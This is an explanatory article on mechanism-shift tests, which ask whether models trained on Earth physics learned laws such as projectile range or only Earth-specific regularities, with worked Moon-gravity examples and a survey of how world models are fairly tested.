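# Mechanism-shift transfer tests of whether a model learned physical laws or Earth-specific regularities

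## What does the Moon test ask of a model?

A mechanism-shift test checks whether a machine-learning model has learned a law of physics or only patterns that hold under its training conditions. The experimenter trains the model on one physical world, often a simulation of ordinary life on Earth. They then change something the law allows to vary, such as the strength of gravity, and compare the model's predictions with what the law gives for the new world.

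In the simplest case, a model trains on thousands of throws of a ball on Earth, each recorded with its launch speed, launch angle and landing distance, until it can predict new throws there to within a few centimetres. The experimenter then wants a prediction for the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong. A ball that leaves the ground at 10 metres per second and 45 degrees lands about 10 metres away on Earth and about 62 metres away on the Moon.

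Physicists get both distances from one formula, range = v² sin 2θ / g, where v is the launch speed, θ the launch angle and g the gravitational acceleration (9.8 m/s² on Earth, 1.62 m/s² on the Moon). The formula assumes flat ground and no air. For this test, it is a *law*, meaning a relation that holds across a family of situations. g is a *parameter* of the law, constant within one world but free to differ between worlds. The *mechanism* is the process by which causes produce an effect. Here the throw sets the ball moving and gravity accelerates it downward at a constant rate until it hits the ground. For the Moon question, the mechanism is the form of the law with its parameters left open, so a model that has learned it has learned that the range is v² sin 2θ divided by g, whatever the value of g.

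On Earth, the rule that range equals 0.102 times v² sin 2θ works just as well, because 0.102 is 1 divided by 9.8. This rule is an *Earth-specific regularity*, a pattern that predicts well only under Earth's conditions. Another is that heavy things fall faster than light ones, as a stone falls faster than a feather. Air resistance produces that pattern, so on the airless Moon the stone and the feather land together. Running the test on the real Moon would both weaken gravity and remove the air, which is one reason to use a simulator, where the experimenter can change one condition at a time.

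### Causes and correlations

Suppose the thrower in the training data tends to throw heavy balls gently. Weight then predicts range quite well, so a correlational learner, which keeps any cue that lowers its prediction error, will use it. Causal learning instead aims to predict what would happen if someone intervened to change one thing. Without air resistance, a heavier ball thrown at the same speed and angle would land in the same place.

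*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021), a review of what causality research offers to machine learning, describes a statistical model as one that predicts some variables from others as long as experimental conditions stay the same, whereas a causal model also covers interventions. In the review's example, the number of storks predicts birth rates in Europe reasonably well, but adding storks would not bring more babies. The review ranks models by how much they can answer, with statistical models at the bottom, causal models in the middle and the differential equations of physics at the top. Statistical models are the easiest to learn from data, while the differential equations usually need a clever human to write them down.

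A small simulation by Moneda (2021), in *An introduction to Independent Causal Mechanisms*, measures the difference. He generates 5,000 data points in each of two environments. In both, a cause produces an outcome with a true coefficient of 1, and the outcome produces a by-product. The environments differ in how widely the cause varies and in how strongly the outcome drives the by-product. Predicting the outcome from the cause alone gives an estimated coefficient of 1.07 in one environment and 1.02 in the other. Predicting it from the by-product alone gives 0.11 and 0.67. Using both inputs, as a learner trained only to minimize error would, makes the coefficient on the cause unstable too, at 1.04 in one environment and 0.52 in the other.

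The Moon question is harder than the stork example because a model can drop every misleading correlation and still fail on the Moon. The rule with 0.102 in it contains no spurious cue. Throwing harder makes the ball go farther, and the rule correctly predicts what would happen if the thrower changed the speed or the angle. The rule is causal knowledge about Earth, but it fails on the Moon because g never varied in the training data, so the effect of g is built into the number 0.102.

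### Why anything should carry over

The idea of independent causal mechanisms is the reason to expect that knowledge gained in one world will help in another. In the standard example, higher places are colder, by roughly 1 °C per 100 metres, and altitude is clearly the cause. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) points out that one could lift a thermometer with a balloon to measure the temperature higher up, whereas heating a place does not normally raise its altitude.

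Now take weather stations in two countries and record the altitude A and the average annual temperature T of each. The joint distribution P(A, T), which describes how often each combination occurs, splits into factors in two ways:

P(A, T) = P(A) · P(T | A) = P(T) · P(A | T)

Both splits are arithmetically correct, but only the one into P(A) and P(T | A) follows the direction of causation. P(A) describes where the stations are, and P(T | A), the distribution of temperatures at a given altitude, reflects the physics of the atmosphere. Schölkopf and colleagues compare Austria with Switzerland and expect P(A) to differ while P(T | A) stays close to the same. The contrast is starker between Switzerland and the Netherlands, where the land hardly rises above the sea, though the physics that makes high places cold is the same in both countries. A low annual average is good evidence that a station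 is high up in Switzerland but cannot be in the Netherlands, so P(A | T) has to change along with P(T).

In practice the match is rougher. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* describes German weather data in which the mountains all lie in the south, far from the sea, so latitude and distance from the coast also affect the temperatures. The Netherlands is north of Switzerland and on the coast, so a rule fitted to Swiss stations would be somewhat off there unless latitude and the sea were added as causes, even though the atmospheric physics is the same. Latitude is much like g in the ball example. It varies little within one small country but differs in the next, so a model trained in only one country has little chance to learn its effect.

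Schölkopf and colleagues state the general principle that the process generating a system's variables consists of autonomous modules that "do not inform or influence each other". Changing one module therefore leaves the others as they were, so a thrower who builds up more muscle does not alter gravity. It should also be impossible to infer one module from another, such as the value of g from a complete record of launch speeds without the landings. The principle has exceptions where evolution or a designer has tuned the modules to each other, and a human arm that has only worked under Earth's gravity may well be one of them.

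Economists had this idea long before machine learning researchers did. Schölkopf and colleagues credit an early statement of it to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, citing the assumption in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) that changing one equation in a system leaves the others intact. Economists called this robustness *autonomy*, a concept Haavelmo took from Ragnar Frisch. It was useful because a government planning a new tax needs to know which regularities in its statistics will survive the tax. Economists asked of any relation, "How autonomous is it?", treating autonomy as a matter of degree. The same applies to the ball, where the rule with 0.102 in it holds for a different thrower but not on a different planet, while the law with g left open holds in both cases.

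A trained model may not be made of separable modules, even if the world is. *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (Besserve, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a toy program that draws a pair of eyes in two steps, one for the distance between the eyes and one for the shape of each eye. Many different pairs of steps produce exactly the same training images, but only pairs very close to the true one still produce the right images when the spacing step is stretched to move the eyes apart. The paper also finds, again in toy examples, that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, can work against a clean separation. A model of thrown balls could likewise fit every throw on Earth without representing the strength of gravity in any single place.

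An easier version of the Moon test could let the model train on a handful of lunar throws. If only one module has changed, a model with the right causal structure should have little to update and should adapt quickly. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Lachapelle, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) proposed using speed of adaptation as a signal for finding the correct causal structure. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2020) examined the case of one cause and one effect and found that the proposal holds only in part. It compared a model that has the causal direction right with one that has it backwards, measuring how far each model's parameters had to move after a change in the data. When the change is in the cause and the variables have K possible values, the squared distance is at least K times larger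 for the backwards model. When the change is in the effect, the backwards model sometimes adapts faster.

The Moon changes how far a given throw travels, so the change is to the effect rather than the cause. Le Priol and colleagues study a cruder change to the effect, one that cuts its link to the cause entirely. Quick adaptation to lunar throws would be weaker evidence that a model learned physical laws than correctly predicting their range without having seen any.

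### Two meanings of "mechanism shift"

The name of the test invites a misreading. In the causality literature, a mechanism is the complete rule that produces one variable from its direct causes, numbers included, and a mechanism shift is a change in any such rule. Schölkopf and colleagues use the word in this sense in their "Sparse Mechanism Shift" hypothesis, which holds that a small change in a distribution usually affects only a few of the mechanisms behind it. By that usage a trip to the Moon does change the mechanism that turns speed and angle into range R:

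On Earth, R = v² sin 2θ / 9.8

On the Moon, R = v² sin 2θ / 1.62

In the Moon test, however, the mechanism is the form of the law, and the form stays fixed. So the same word seems to name both the thing that changes and the thing that does not. The conflict disappears once g counts as a variable instead of as part of the rule:

R = v² sin 2θ / g, with g = 9.8 on Earth and g = 1.62 on the Moon

The equation for R is now the same in both worlds, and only the value of g differs. A causality researcher would still call this a mechanism shift, because the simple mechanism that assigns g its value has changed. Choosing one description over the other doesn't change the predicted range of any throw.

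*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) distinguishes "cause variability", where the distribution of causes changes from place to place but the mechanism stays the same, from "mechanism variability", where the mechanism changes but the distribution of causes stays the same. One of its examples of cause variability is altitude and temperature across countries. Repeating the same set of throws on the Moon is also cause variability if g is one of the causes, but it is mechanism variability if g belongs to the mechanism. In practice, a model with an input for g can at least be given the lunar value, while a model whose only inputs are speed and angle gets no information that the throw is on the Moon.

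Research papers sometimes use other planets as examples, and they do not always treat g the same way. Longa and Henriques (2024), in *Interpretable Representation Learning from Videos using Nonlinear Priors*, point out that someone who has only ever dropped a hammer on Earth can still reason about how it would fall on Jupiter. Their model trains on a video of a falling object and then generates a video of the fall on Jupiter. To produce the new video, they replace the equation for height, y = 1 − t², with y = 1 − 2.53t², cut off at the ground, where 2.53 is the ratio of Jupiter's gravity to Earth's. They list this change as a "mechanism intervention", although in the terms of the Moon test it changes only a parameter.

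They use the same label for a pendulum to which they add air drag. Their general formula for the pendulum already has a drag coefficient, which they set to zero for the original video, so adding drag changes only a parameter. Adding drag to a formula without that coefficient would change the form of the law. Whether a change affects the form of a law or only a parameter therefore depends on how general the starting formula is.

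In both cases the researchers give the model its equation of motion. The network learns only how each frame corresponds to the object's height or the pendulum's angle. The Jupiter video shows that a model with the law built in can apply it to another planet, which is useful but different from finding the law in the data.

*Semigroup-JEPA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies world models, which are learned models that predict how a situation will develop, often given an action. It illustrates the benefit of real knowledge of dynamics with a model that trains on Earth and still works on Mars. The network receives g, the strength of gravity, as an input alongside the robot's action. It trains on simulations from a narrow range of gravities and is then tested on a much wider range. It isn't given the equation of motion, so it has to learn from the training data how g affects a falling object.

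## Why can Earth data alone not settle the question?

A thrown ball moves sideways and vertically at the same time, and the two motions can be worked out separately. OpenStax's *Projectile Motion*, a textbook chapter that ignores air resistance, gives the equations. Nothing pushes the ball sideways after launch, so in t seconds it covers a horizontal distance of

x = v cos θ · t

Vertically it starts upward at v sin θ, and gravity changes that speed at a constant rate, so its height is

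y = v sin θ · t − ½ g t²

The ball lands when y returns to zero. One solution is t = 0, the moment of launch, and the other is the flight time:

T = 2v sin θ / g

Multiplying the flight time by the sideways speed gives 2v² sin θ cos θ / g. Because 2 sin θ cos θ equals sin 2θ, the range is

R = v² sin 2θ / g

A ball launched at 10 metres per second and 45 degrees has a sideways speed and an initial upward speed of 7.07 metres per second each. With g at 9.81 m/s², it stays up for 1.44 seconds and lands 10.2 metres away. NASA's *Moon* fact page lists lunar gravity as 1.62 m/s², which gives a flight of 8.73 seconds and a range of 61.7 metres. The sideways speed is the same in both places, so the ball goes about six times as far on the Moon only because it stays up about six times as long.

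### Three predictors that agree on Earth

Here are three rules that someone could extract from the same Earth throws:

- Fitted constant: R = 0.102 v² sin 2θ
- True law: R = v² sin 2θ / g
- Tangent: R = (0.204 − 0.0104 g) v² sin 2θ

The tangent rule replaces the curve 1/g with the straight line that touches it at g = 9.81. For the throw at 10 metres per second and 45 degrees, the rules predict these ranges in metres:

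| Rule | g = 9.81 (Earth) | g = 9.3 | g = 10.3 | g = 1.62 (Moon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted constant | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| True law | 10.2 | 10.75 | 9.71 | 61.7 |
| Tangent | 10.2 | 10.72 | 9.68 | 18.7 |

Training on gravities from 9.3 to 10.3 m/s² would show that the fitted constant is wrong, because its predictions are off by about half a metre at either end. The tangent's error would be much harder to detect, since it is only 3 centimetres there. As a fraction of the true range, the tangent's error is ((g − 9.81) / 9.81)². Squaring keeps the error small when gravity is close to Earth's, so it stays below 0.3% for all the training gravities, but it reaches 70% on the Moon.

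Gravity naturally varies even less across Earth's surface, from about 9.76 m/s² on a high mountain in Peru to 9.83 m/s² at the Arctic Ocean. This difference would make the same throw go about 7 centimetres farther on the mountain. The tangent would predict the range in both places to within a quarter of a millimetre. Throws from all over the planet could therefore teach a model that range falls as gravity rises, but ordinary measurements would be too coarse to show how the curve bends.

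Neural networks tend to continue in straight lines beyond their training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied ReLU networks, a standard type whose output consists of straight pieces joined together. They proved that, under idealized training conditions, the output of a two-layer network approaches a straight line along any direction leading away from the origin. They also trained networks in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings and fitted straight lines to the outputs beyond the training range. In over 96% of the results, the line accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Experimenters commonly centre the gravity input on its training average, which places the Moon far from the origin.

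A network would not learn exactly the tangent at 9.81, but that makes little difference. For gravities between 9.3 and 10.3, the best straight-line fit predicts the distance of this throw to within 1.3 centimetres, and extending that line to the Moon's gravity gives 18.8 metres. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) notes that the theorem covers only ReLU networks. It also reports a test of a network with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, whose predictions diverged from the truth on both sides of the training range.

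A straight line is sometimes right, however. The height formula contains g only in the term ½gt², so the height at a given time is linear in g. Liu and colleagues make the same point about the step from one moment of free flight to the next. A model that predicts the motion step by step could therefore learn the right line from a narrow range of gravities and extend it correctly, while a model that predicts the landing distance directly has to learn a curve. Even so, Liu and colleagues note that low error at the training gravities does not by itself limit the error at a new one.

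Two predictors that perform similarly in training conditions can differ widely outside them. *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026) compares a predictor built on the law of motion with a neural network trained on 4,000 simulated objects. Each object contains a hidden mass that shifts its centre of mass, and both predictors can adjust using data from simulated throws. When the hidden masses resemble those in training, the network adjusts faster, reaching a landing error of 3 centimetres after about 1.5 throws, compared with 2.5 for the law-based predictor. After eight throws, the network's error is 1.3 to 1.5 centimetres and the law-based predictor's is 1.1. When the hidden masses are outside the training range, both start with an error of about 5 centimetres. Eight throws again reduce the law-based predictor's error to 1.1 centimetres, but the network's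 stays at about 5.

### When gravity never varies

If every training throw has the same g, the data can't determine how range depends on g. They show only how range depends on speed and angle at g = 9.81 m/s², and any rule that gives the right ranges there fits perfectly, whatever it predicts at other values of g. Statisticians call such a dependence *non-identifiable* because no amount of the same kind of data can determine it.

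A lemma in Mabrok (2026), in *Open-World Law-to-Action*, a paper on robots that learn how doors and drawers move by pushing them, makes this precise. Suppose an experimenter fits the throws with two terms:

R = a · v² sin 2θ + b · g · v² sin 2θ

On Earth the quantity multiplying b is always 9.81 times the quantity multiplying a. The lemma shows that the data then fix only the combination a + 9.81b, which must equal 0.102 here. The fitted constant satisfies this with a = 0.102 and b = 0, and the tangent satisfies it with a = 0.204 and b = −0.0104. A third rule, with a = 0 and b = 0.0104, also satisfies it, but wrongly predicts that balls fly farther under stronger gravity and puts the lunar landing at 1.7 metres. More Earth throws could not rule it out, because all three rules make the same predictions on Earth.

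On Earth data, a preference for simple formulas would favor the Earth-specific rule over the law. Mabrok's method penalizes each extra coefficient, so it drops any term that does not improve the fit. Applied to Earth throws, the same preference would discard g and keep the fitted constant, because that is the simplest rule that fits.

Mabrok's simulated robots face this problem when they lift drawers. Weight and friction both resist an upward push, so a robot that has only lifted the drawer can learn their sum but not their separate sizes, and the fit attributes the whole sum to friction. Suppose the weight is 10 newtons and the friction is 4. Lowering the drawer slowly requires an upward force of 6 newtons, because friction now helps hold it up. The fitted rule instead predicts a downward push of 14 newtons, an error of 20 newtons, or twice the weight. Letting the drawer sink a short way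 separates the two forces, because friction reverses direction and weight doesn't. The equivalent for the ball is a set of throws under different gravity.

Xu and colleagues found a similar failure in neural networks. They held one input at 0.1 throughout training and let it vary in the test. The true relation was linear. These networks can extrapolate linear relations correctly when the training data cover all directions, but their errors were much larger when one input was held constant during training.

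Published experiments on projectile motion often hold gravity constant. The network in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) takes a horizontal distance, a launch speed and an angle, and outputs the ball's height at that distance, with g fixed at 9.81 m/s² in every example. It trains on speeds from 30 to 60 metres per second and is then tested on a throw at 65. This is an *input-range shift*, in which the law and its parameters stay the same but an input such as speed leaves the training range. Success at 65 metres per second would not be evidence that the network could predict throws on the Moon, because it has no input for gravity.

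*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also uses a single value of g, 9.8, but its model receives the first three frames of each motion before predicting the rest. A ball's positions in three frames are enough to calculate g, so a model of this type could in principle respond to lunar gravity without a separate input for it. But training with one value of g doesn't require the model to learn this, because it can fit the data by treating g as a constant.

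### Breaking the tie with outside knowledge

A physicist who has only ever thrown balls on Earth can still get the Moon right, by using knowledge that isn't in the throws. Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, show how much units of measurement alone can contribute. Range is in metres, speed in metres per second, g in metres per second squared and mass in kilograms. The only way to combine these into metres is v²/g, multiplied by a pure number that can depend on the angle:

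R = β(θ) · v² / g

Mass cannot appear in the formula because no other input has units that include kilograms, so nothing could cancel them. Villar and colleagues derive the formula without training data, except for the function β(θ). Data from throws on Earth are then enough to show that β(θ) is sin 2θ, and the formula gives the range on the Moon.

The same reasoning shows the problem with the fitted constant, which must contain an unstated physical quantity. Its value is 0.102 in seconds squared per metre but becomes 0.031 if the experimenter measures in feet, whereas a pure number would not change.

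Villar and colleagues also tried to recover a missing quantity from data. They trained models to predict a double pendulum whose parts hang from springs. One model had to give consistent predictions under any rotation of the coordinate axes. The researchers did not give it the direction of gravity but let it learn an extra vector, which came out parallel to gravity to within 0.00016 radians. The model could recover the direction even though gravity never changed, but only because the researchers had built in the rule about rotations.

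Xu and colleagues supplied the extra knowledge through the inputs. They trained a network on small systems of stars in which the central star always had a mass of 100 kilograms, then tested it with that mass and the range of the other masses doubled. The network failed with the original inputs but succeeded when they added an input that already combined mass and distance as Newton's law of gravitation does.

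Villar and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from units works only if the list of quantities is complete. Air resistance matters for a large or fast projectile, so the list must also include the projectile's size and the density of the air. Air density is measured in kilograms per cubic metre, which can cancel the kilograms in the projectile's mass, so mass can affect the range after all.

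### The hammer and the feather

In 1971 the Apollo 15 commander David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather together on the Moon, showing that the rule that heavy things fall faster than light ones fails there. NASA's *The Apollo 15 Hammer-Feather Drop* (2018) quotes the mission's science report, which gives 1.32 kilograms for the hammer, 0.03 kilograms for the feather and about 1.6 metres for the height. The hammer was 44 times as heavy, but the two hit the ground together, to within the precision of Scott's release.

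An object dropped from rest without air falls a height h = ½gt², so its fall time is

t = √(2h / g)

For a drop from 1.6 metres, this gives a fall time of 1.41 seconds on the Moon and 0.57 seconds on an Earth without air. The formula does not include mass, so the two objects take the same time to fall in each case.

The lunar drop is a *correlation shift*, meaning that a cue that went with the outcome in training no longer does so in the test. The equation in *Demonstrating Martian Gravity* (2016) shows why the cue stops working. For an object of mass m and volume V falling at speed v, the downward acceleration is

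a = g − ½ρCAv² / m − ρVg / m

Here ρ is the density of the air, A is the area the object presents to it, and C is a number that depends on the object's shape. The second term is drag and the third is buoyancy, the upward push that lifts a balloon. Both contain 1/m, so air slows a light object more than a heavy one of the same size and shape. On the Moon ρ is zero, so both terms vanish and only a = g remains. The law is the same as on Earth and only the values of ρ and g have changed, so the drop is a *parameter shift* in air density and gravity, a test with parameter values absent from training.

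Because gravity and air both change, a model can get half of the answer right. A model that ignores air but keeps Earth's gravity would predict that the hammer and feather land together after 0.57 seconds. One that adjusts for gravity but still relies on weight might predict that the hammer lands after 1.41 seconds and the feather lands later.

Earth data can do more to correct the rule that heavier objects fall faster than to reveal the effect of g. According to NASA's *Hammer Versus Feather on the Moon*, Galileo noted that two heavy balls of different masses reached the ground at the same time. Xu and colleagues describe a spurious correlation as the absence of some combinations of features from the training data, as when every photograph of a camel also shows a desert. For falling objects, the missing combinations are light things that fall fast, such as ball bearings, and heavy things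 that fall slowly, such as parachutists. Both exist on Earth, so an experimenter can add them to the training data.

A feather can fall as fast as a stone on Earth even without a vacuum. Lunazzi and de Paula (2008), in *Corpos no interior de um recipiente fechado e transparente em queda livre*, put both in a closed transparent bottle and dropped it. The air inside falls with them, so they hardly move relative to it and experience almost no drag. Gravity and air density keep their usual values, which makes the bottle a cleaner test of the weight rule than the Moon.

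Air resistance can also make objects fall as if gravity were weaker. *Demonstrating Martian Gravity* describes a large, light box with a mass of 0.296 kilograms, including the air inside it. By the equation above, the box takes about 1.04 seconds to fall 2 metres on Earth, the same time as a stone on Mars. Someone who timed only the box could not tell whether weak gravity or air resistance made it fall slowly. Dropping a stone beside it would show which, because on Earth the stone would land in 0.64 seconds.

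## How is a fair test built?

The hammer and feather drop on the Moon changed both gravity and air, so a wrong prediction could have more than one cause. A cleaner test changes only one thing, which can be the range of the inputs, a parameter, a correlation or the law itself.

| Change | Example with a thrown ball | Rules that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Input range | Training throws reach 15 m/s, test throws 30 m/s | Fitted constant, true law |
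| Parameter | The test throws take place on the Moon | True law |
| Correlation | The thrower throws heavy balls gently in training and hard in the test | Fitted constant, true law |
| Law | Force sets the ball's velocity instead of its acceleration | Neither |

The fitted formula, R = 0.102 v² sin 2θ, predicts faster throws on Earth as well as the true law does, so an input-range shift cannot distinguish them, and a model that passes may still have Earth's gravity built in. The shift tests whether a model has learned how the outcome depends on inputs such as speed, and a model that fails has not learned even the Earth rule in a general form. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, built such a test from videos of simulated balls. The training balls had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4 in the simulator's units. The test used smaller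 and larger balls, and speeds below 0.8 or above 4.5, while gravity stayed the same.

A law change has the opposite problem, because knowing the real law doesn't help. If force determined velocity instead of acceleration, a ball would drop straight down on leaving the hand, because nothing would be pushing it sideways. A model that had learned Newton's laws perfectly would get this wrong unless someone told it the new rule or showed it examples. The test therefore measures how well a model follows an unfamiliar rule or learns one from examples.

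Strictly speaking, only parameter and correlation shifts are mechanism-shift tests, because they keep the form of the law but remove a regularity that worked as well as the law in training. A parameter shift tests whether the model relies on the constant 0.102, and a correlation shift tests whether it predicts range from weight. Kang and colleagues also ran a correlation shift, training on fast blue balls and slow red ones and then testing on slow blue ones.

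Papers label these changes differently. Gu and Yan (2026) describe changing the "law" when they make every moving part of a machine 1.4 times as dense in *FoLaSim*, a simulator for testing models that predict robot motion. The equation of motion keeps its form, so this is a parameter shift.

### What the model can know about the new world

The simplest method is to tell the model the new parameter. Liu and colleagues supply gravity as a number, and *PhysEditWorld* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a video generator's text prompt, as in "gravity: 0.25g".

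Alternatively, the model has to infer the parameter from what it observes. Three video frames of a falling ball, a time δ apart, show heights y₀, y₁ and y₂, and these give gravity:

g = −(y₀ − 2y₁ + y₂) / δ²

With frames a tenth of a second apart, the combination in brackets is about 9.8 centimetres on Earth and 1.6 centimetres on the Moon. If each height has a typical random error of 1 centimetre, the estimate of g has a typical error of about 2.4 m/s², which is larger than lunar gravity. The model may therefore need many more than three frames if the video is blurry.

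Before testing a world model, an experimenter can check whether the observations contain enough information to infer the physical parameters. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulate a robot finger pushing objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They first train a separate network, using the correct values, to estimate each parameter from 16 steps of the same sensor data. Drag slows a gliding object, so the network can recover drag almost exactly from clips of free gliding. In clips dominated by contact with the finger, its estimates account for only 41% of the variation in drag, or 63% when it is given the object's true state. A different estimator might do better, but the comparison shows that the choice of clip can greatly affect how easily a parameter can be inferred.

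The choice of sensor also matters. When a robot arm closely follows a commanded path, its motors compensate for any extra load, so a video of the arm looks much the same whatever it carries. Gu and Yan found that the effect of a payload on a real arm appeared in the motors' effort, not in the arm's motion.

In the last case, neither a statement nor an observation reveals the parameter. *Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026) simulates a ball that rolls down a ramp into a tower of blocks. The tower starts with the same shape each time, but the density of the blocks varies, which changes how the tower collapses. In another scene, a robot pours liquids of different viscosity. Even someone who knew all of physics could not reliably predict these outcomes without knowing the density or viscosity.

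The same goes for a throw on an unnamed world. If Earth and the Moon are equally likely, the prediction that minimizes the expected squared error for the standard throw, at 10 metres per second and 45 degrees, is 36 metres. This is wrong on both worlds, because the correct distance is 10.2 metres on Earth and 61.7 metres on the Moon. Failure when the world is unnamed is therefore no evidence about whether the model has learned the law. Gu and Yan check for this problem by asking whether all the parameter values that fit the available evidence give the same answer to the test question. If the answers differ, no model can avoid some error, and only error beyond this unavoidable amount counts against the model.

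Some testers accept several answers instead. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026), a benchmark for video generators, simulates three versions of each event with different physical parameters and scores a generated video against the closest one. This avoids penalizing a valid guess but is lenient. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models, warns that scoring only the best match hides how much probability a model gives to wrong or rare outcomes. It recommends drawing many predictions for the same starting point and comparing how often each outcome appears with its true frequency.

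### Paired tests

Once the model has the information it needs, the experimenter can run the same situation twice with one parameter changed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the initial state, including any actions and the camera.
2. Change one parameter.
3. Check that the affected outcome changes by the right amount.
4. Check that everything the parameter does not affect stays the same.

Hu and colleagues follow the first two steps inside a video game engine. They record a player's actions once and replay them at gravities from 0.05 to 20 times Earth's, keeping the starting state, scene and camera rules the same. Any systematic difference between the replays then comes from gravity. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) uses pairs that differ in an object's velocity but share the same history and random sensor noise.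 Noise before the change therefore cannot explain why the predictions differ.

For the third step, Gu and Yan calculate a response gain. For a single outcome, such as range, the gain is the predicted change divided by the true change. A gain of 1 means the predicted change is correct, and a gain of 0 means the prediction didn't change. Moving the standard throw from Earth to the Moon should add 51.5 metres to its range. The fitted constant adds nothing, so its gain is 0. The tangent rule, which replaces the curve 1/g with a straight line, adds 8.5 metres, so its gain is 0.17. The rule that wrongly makes range grow with gravity subtracts 8.5 metres, so its gain is −0.17.

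Because the gain compares changes, errors common to both worlds cancel out. A model that overestimates every throw by 2 metres still has a gain of 1. This helps isolate the response to gravity, but the tester also has to check the predictions themselves in at least one world. Tan and colleagues use a similar measure, a slope ratio, estimated across many episodes with statistical controls for the starting state and the other parameters.

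The fourth step catches a different mistake, treating lunar motion as slowed-down Earth motion. A dropped ball takes 2.46 times as long to fall on the Moon, so a video generator could produce a correct lunar drop by playing an Earth drop in slow motion. This would not work for a thrown ball, because gravity does not affect its sideways motion. In the standard throw, the ball should still move sideways at 7.07 metres per second and land after 61.7 metres, but in the slowed clip it would move sideways at 2.9 metres per second and land after 10.2 metres.

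Features outside the equations should also stay fixed. Wu and colleagues give the example of a ball released at the same velocity under two gravities. Its path should change, but the camera and background should not. Begiristain and colleagues reverse the experiment by changing the camera angle or an object's colour, neither of which should affect the physics. Video generators produce a somewhat different video on every run, so the team compares the change in quality with the variation between repeated runs on the same input. A model whose videos show almost no motion would do well on such checks, so good results are weak evidence without the third step.

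### Innocent explanations of a failure

A model can miss the right answer for reasons unrelated to the law, the most basic being measurement error. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *From Generation to Simulation* that only 6 of 163 papers presenting world models offered a way to query object states or physical parameters while the model runs. Testers therefore usually have to work out positions from the generated images.

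Kang and colleagues run their measuring software on the true videos to measure how much error the software adds. They also compress and decompress the true videos with the model's own encoder and decoder, without predicting anything. One check used Stable Video Diffusion, a public video generator, further trained on videos of balls moving at constant speed. For test balls outside the training range, the velocity error was 0.0104 on the true videos, 0.0107 after compression and decompression, and 0.908 in the model's predictions. The encoder and decoder could represent the unfamiliar motion, so the failure came from the prediction.

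World models that predict internal representations need a similar control. Liu and colleagues train a small network to read positions and velocities from the representation. This network might misread them at an unfamiliar gravity, so they also measure its error on representations of the real frames and subtract it. In a separate test, they restore the true history before every prediction, which shows how much of a long-range failure comes from small errors that build up when the model predicts from its own output.

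Units and frame rate cause trouble when the tester computes effective gravity from a drop, 2h/t². Overestimating the height by a factor of two doubles the answer, and a video that plays 2.46 times too slowly makes Earth look like the Moon. Ratios avoid much of this. If two clips show drops from the same height, the height cancels:

g₁ / g₂ = (t₂ / t₁)²

An unknown frame rate also cancels if it is the same in both clips. That condition isn't needed if a single video shows two balls dropped from different heights. Hu and colleagues also lack a scale in metres because they reconstruct the camera's fall from the images, so they compare accelerations only within a set of matched replays.

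A lunar throw may also leave the picture. The standard throw rises 2.6 metres on Earth but 15.4 metres on the Moon, where it travels six times as far. The experimenter can widen the view or throw more gently, since a lunar throw at 4.1 metres per second follows the same path as the Earth throw at 10. Kang and colleagues leave out frames in which part of a ball is outside the picture. Hu and colleagues score only the motion before landing and discard clips that show too little falling. Discarding clips can inflate the score of a model that often fails to make things fall, so experimenters should report the share of discarded clips with the score.

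An experimenter can change several conditions at once without intending to. Moving a test to the Moon, for example, removes the air and also puts loose soil under anything that walks or drives. Kang and colleagues can separate the effects of size and speed because they test unfamiliar sizes alone, unfamiliar speeds alone, and both together. But all their balls have the same density, so a larger ball is also heavier, which affects collisions. When Begiristain and colleagues replace one object with another, the shape, mass and friction may all change, so a worse prediction does not show which change caused it.

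Finally, the task may be harder or impossible in the new world. In one test by Liu and colleagues, a robot arm has to bounce a ball on a paddle to a height of at least 28 centimetres. Without gravity, a rising ball never comes back down, so no arm could complete the bounce.

Training a comparison model on the new condition shows how well a model can do on the test. Hu and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images and video, to classify the gravity in game clips as low, normal or high. It was right 24.7% of the time, worse than guessing. After training on clips from other scenes that covered the same range of gravities, it was right 95.3% of the time. The clips therefore contained enough information to classify the gravity, but the model had failed to use it before training. This result doesn't show how well the model would handle unseen gravities, because its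 training covered the same range as the test.

An oracle, a version of the model that receives the true state or parameters, helps locate the cause of a failure. Tan and colleagues measured how well a model predicted the effect of a push, on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error of predicting no effect. The error was 0.34, and supplying the object's true parameters barely reduced it. Retraining the final part of the model to predict the difference between the effects of two actions cut the error to 0.19 without any extra information about the parameters, so missing parameters were not the main problem.

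### Scoring the response

A score can measure whether a model's response goes in the right direction or whether it is the right size. Hu and colleagues use an ordering score, the share of pairs in which the clip with the higher requested gravity also shows the higher acceleration. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect order gives 1. In one example, a video generator trained on their data was asked for 0.25, 0.75 and 10 times Earth's gravity and produced accelerations of 0.18, 0.40 and 0.62 in arbitrary units. That order gives a score of 1, even though a 40-fold increase in requested gravity raised the measured acceleration only about 3.5-fold. Part of that gap could come from the reconstruction if its scale varies between clips.

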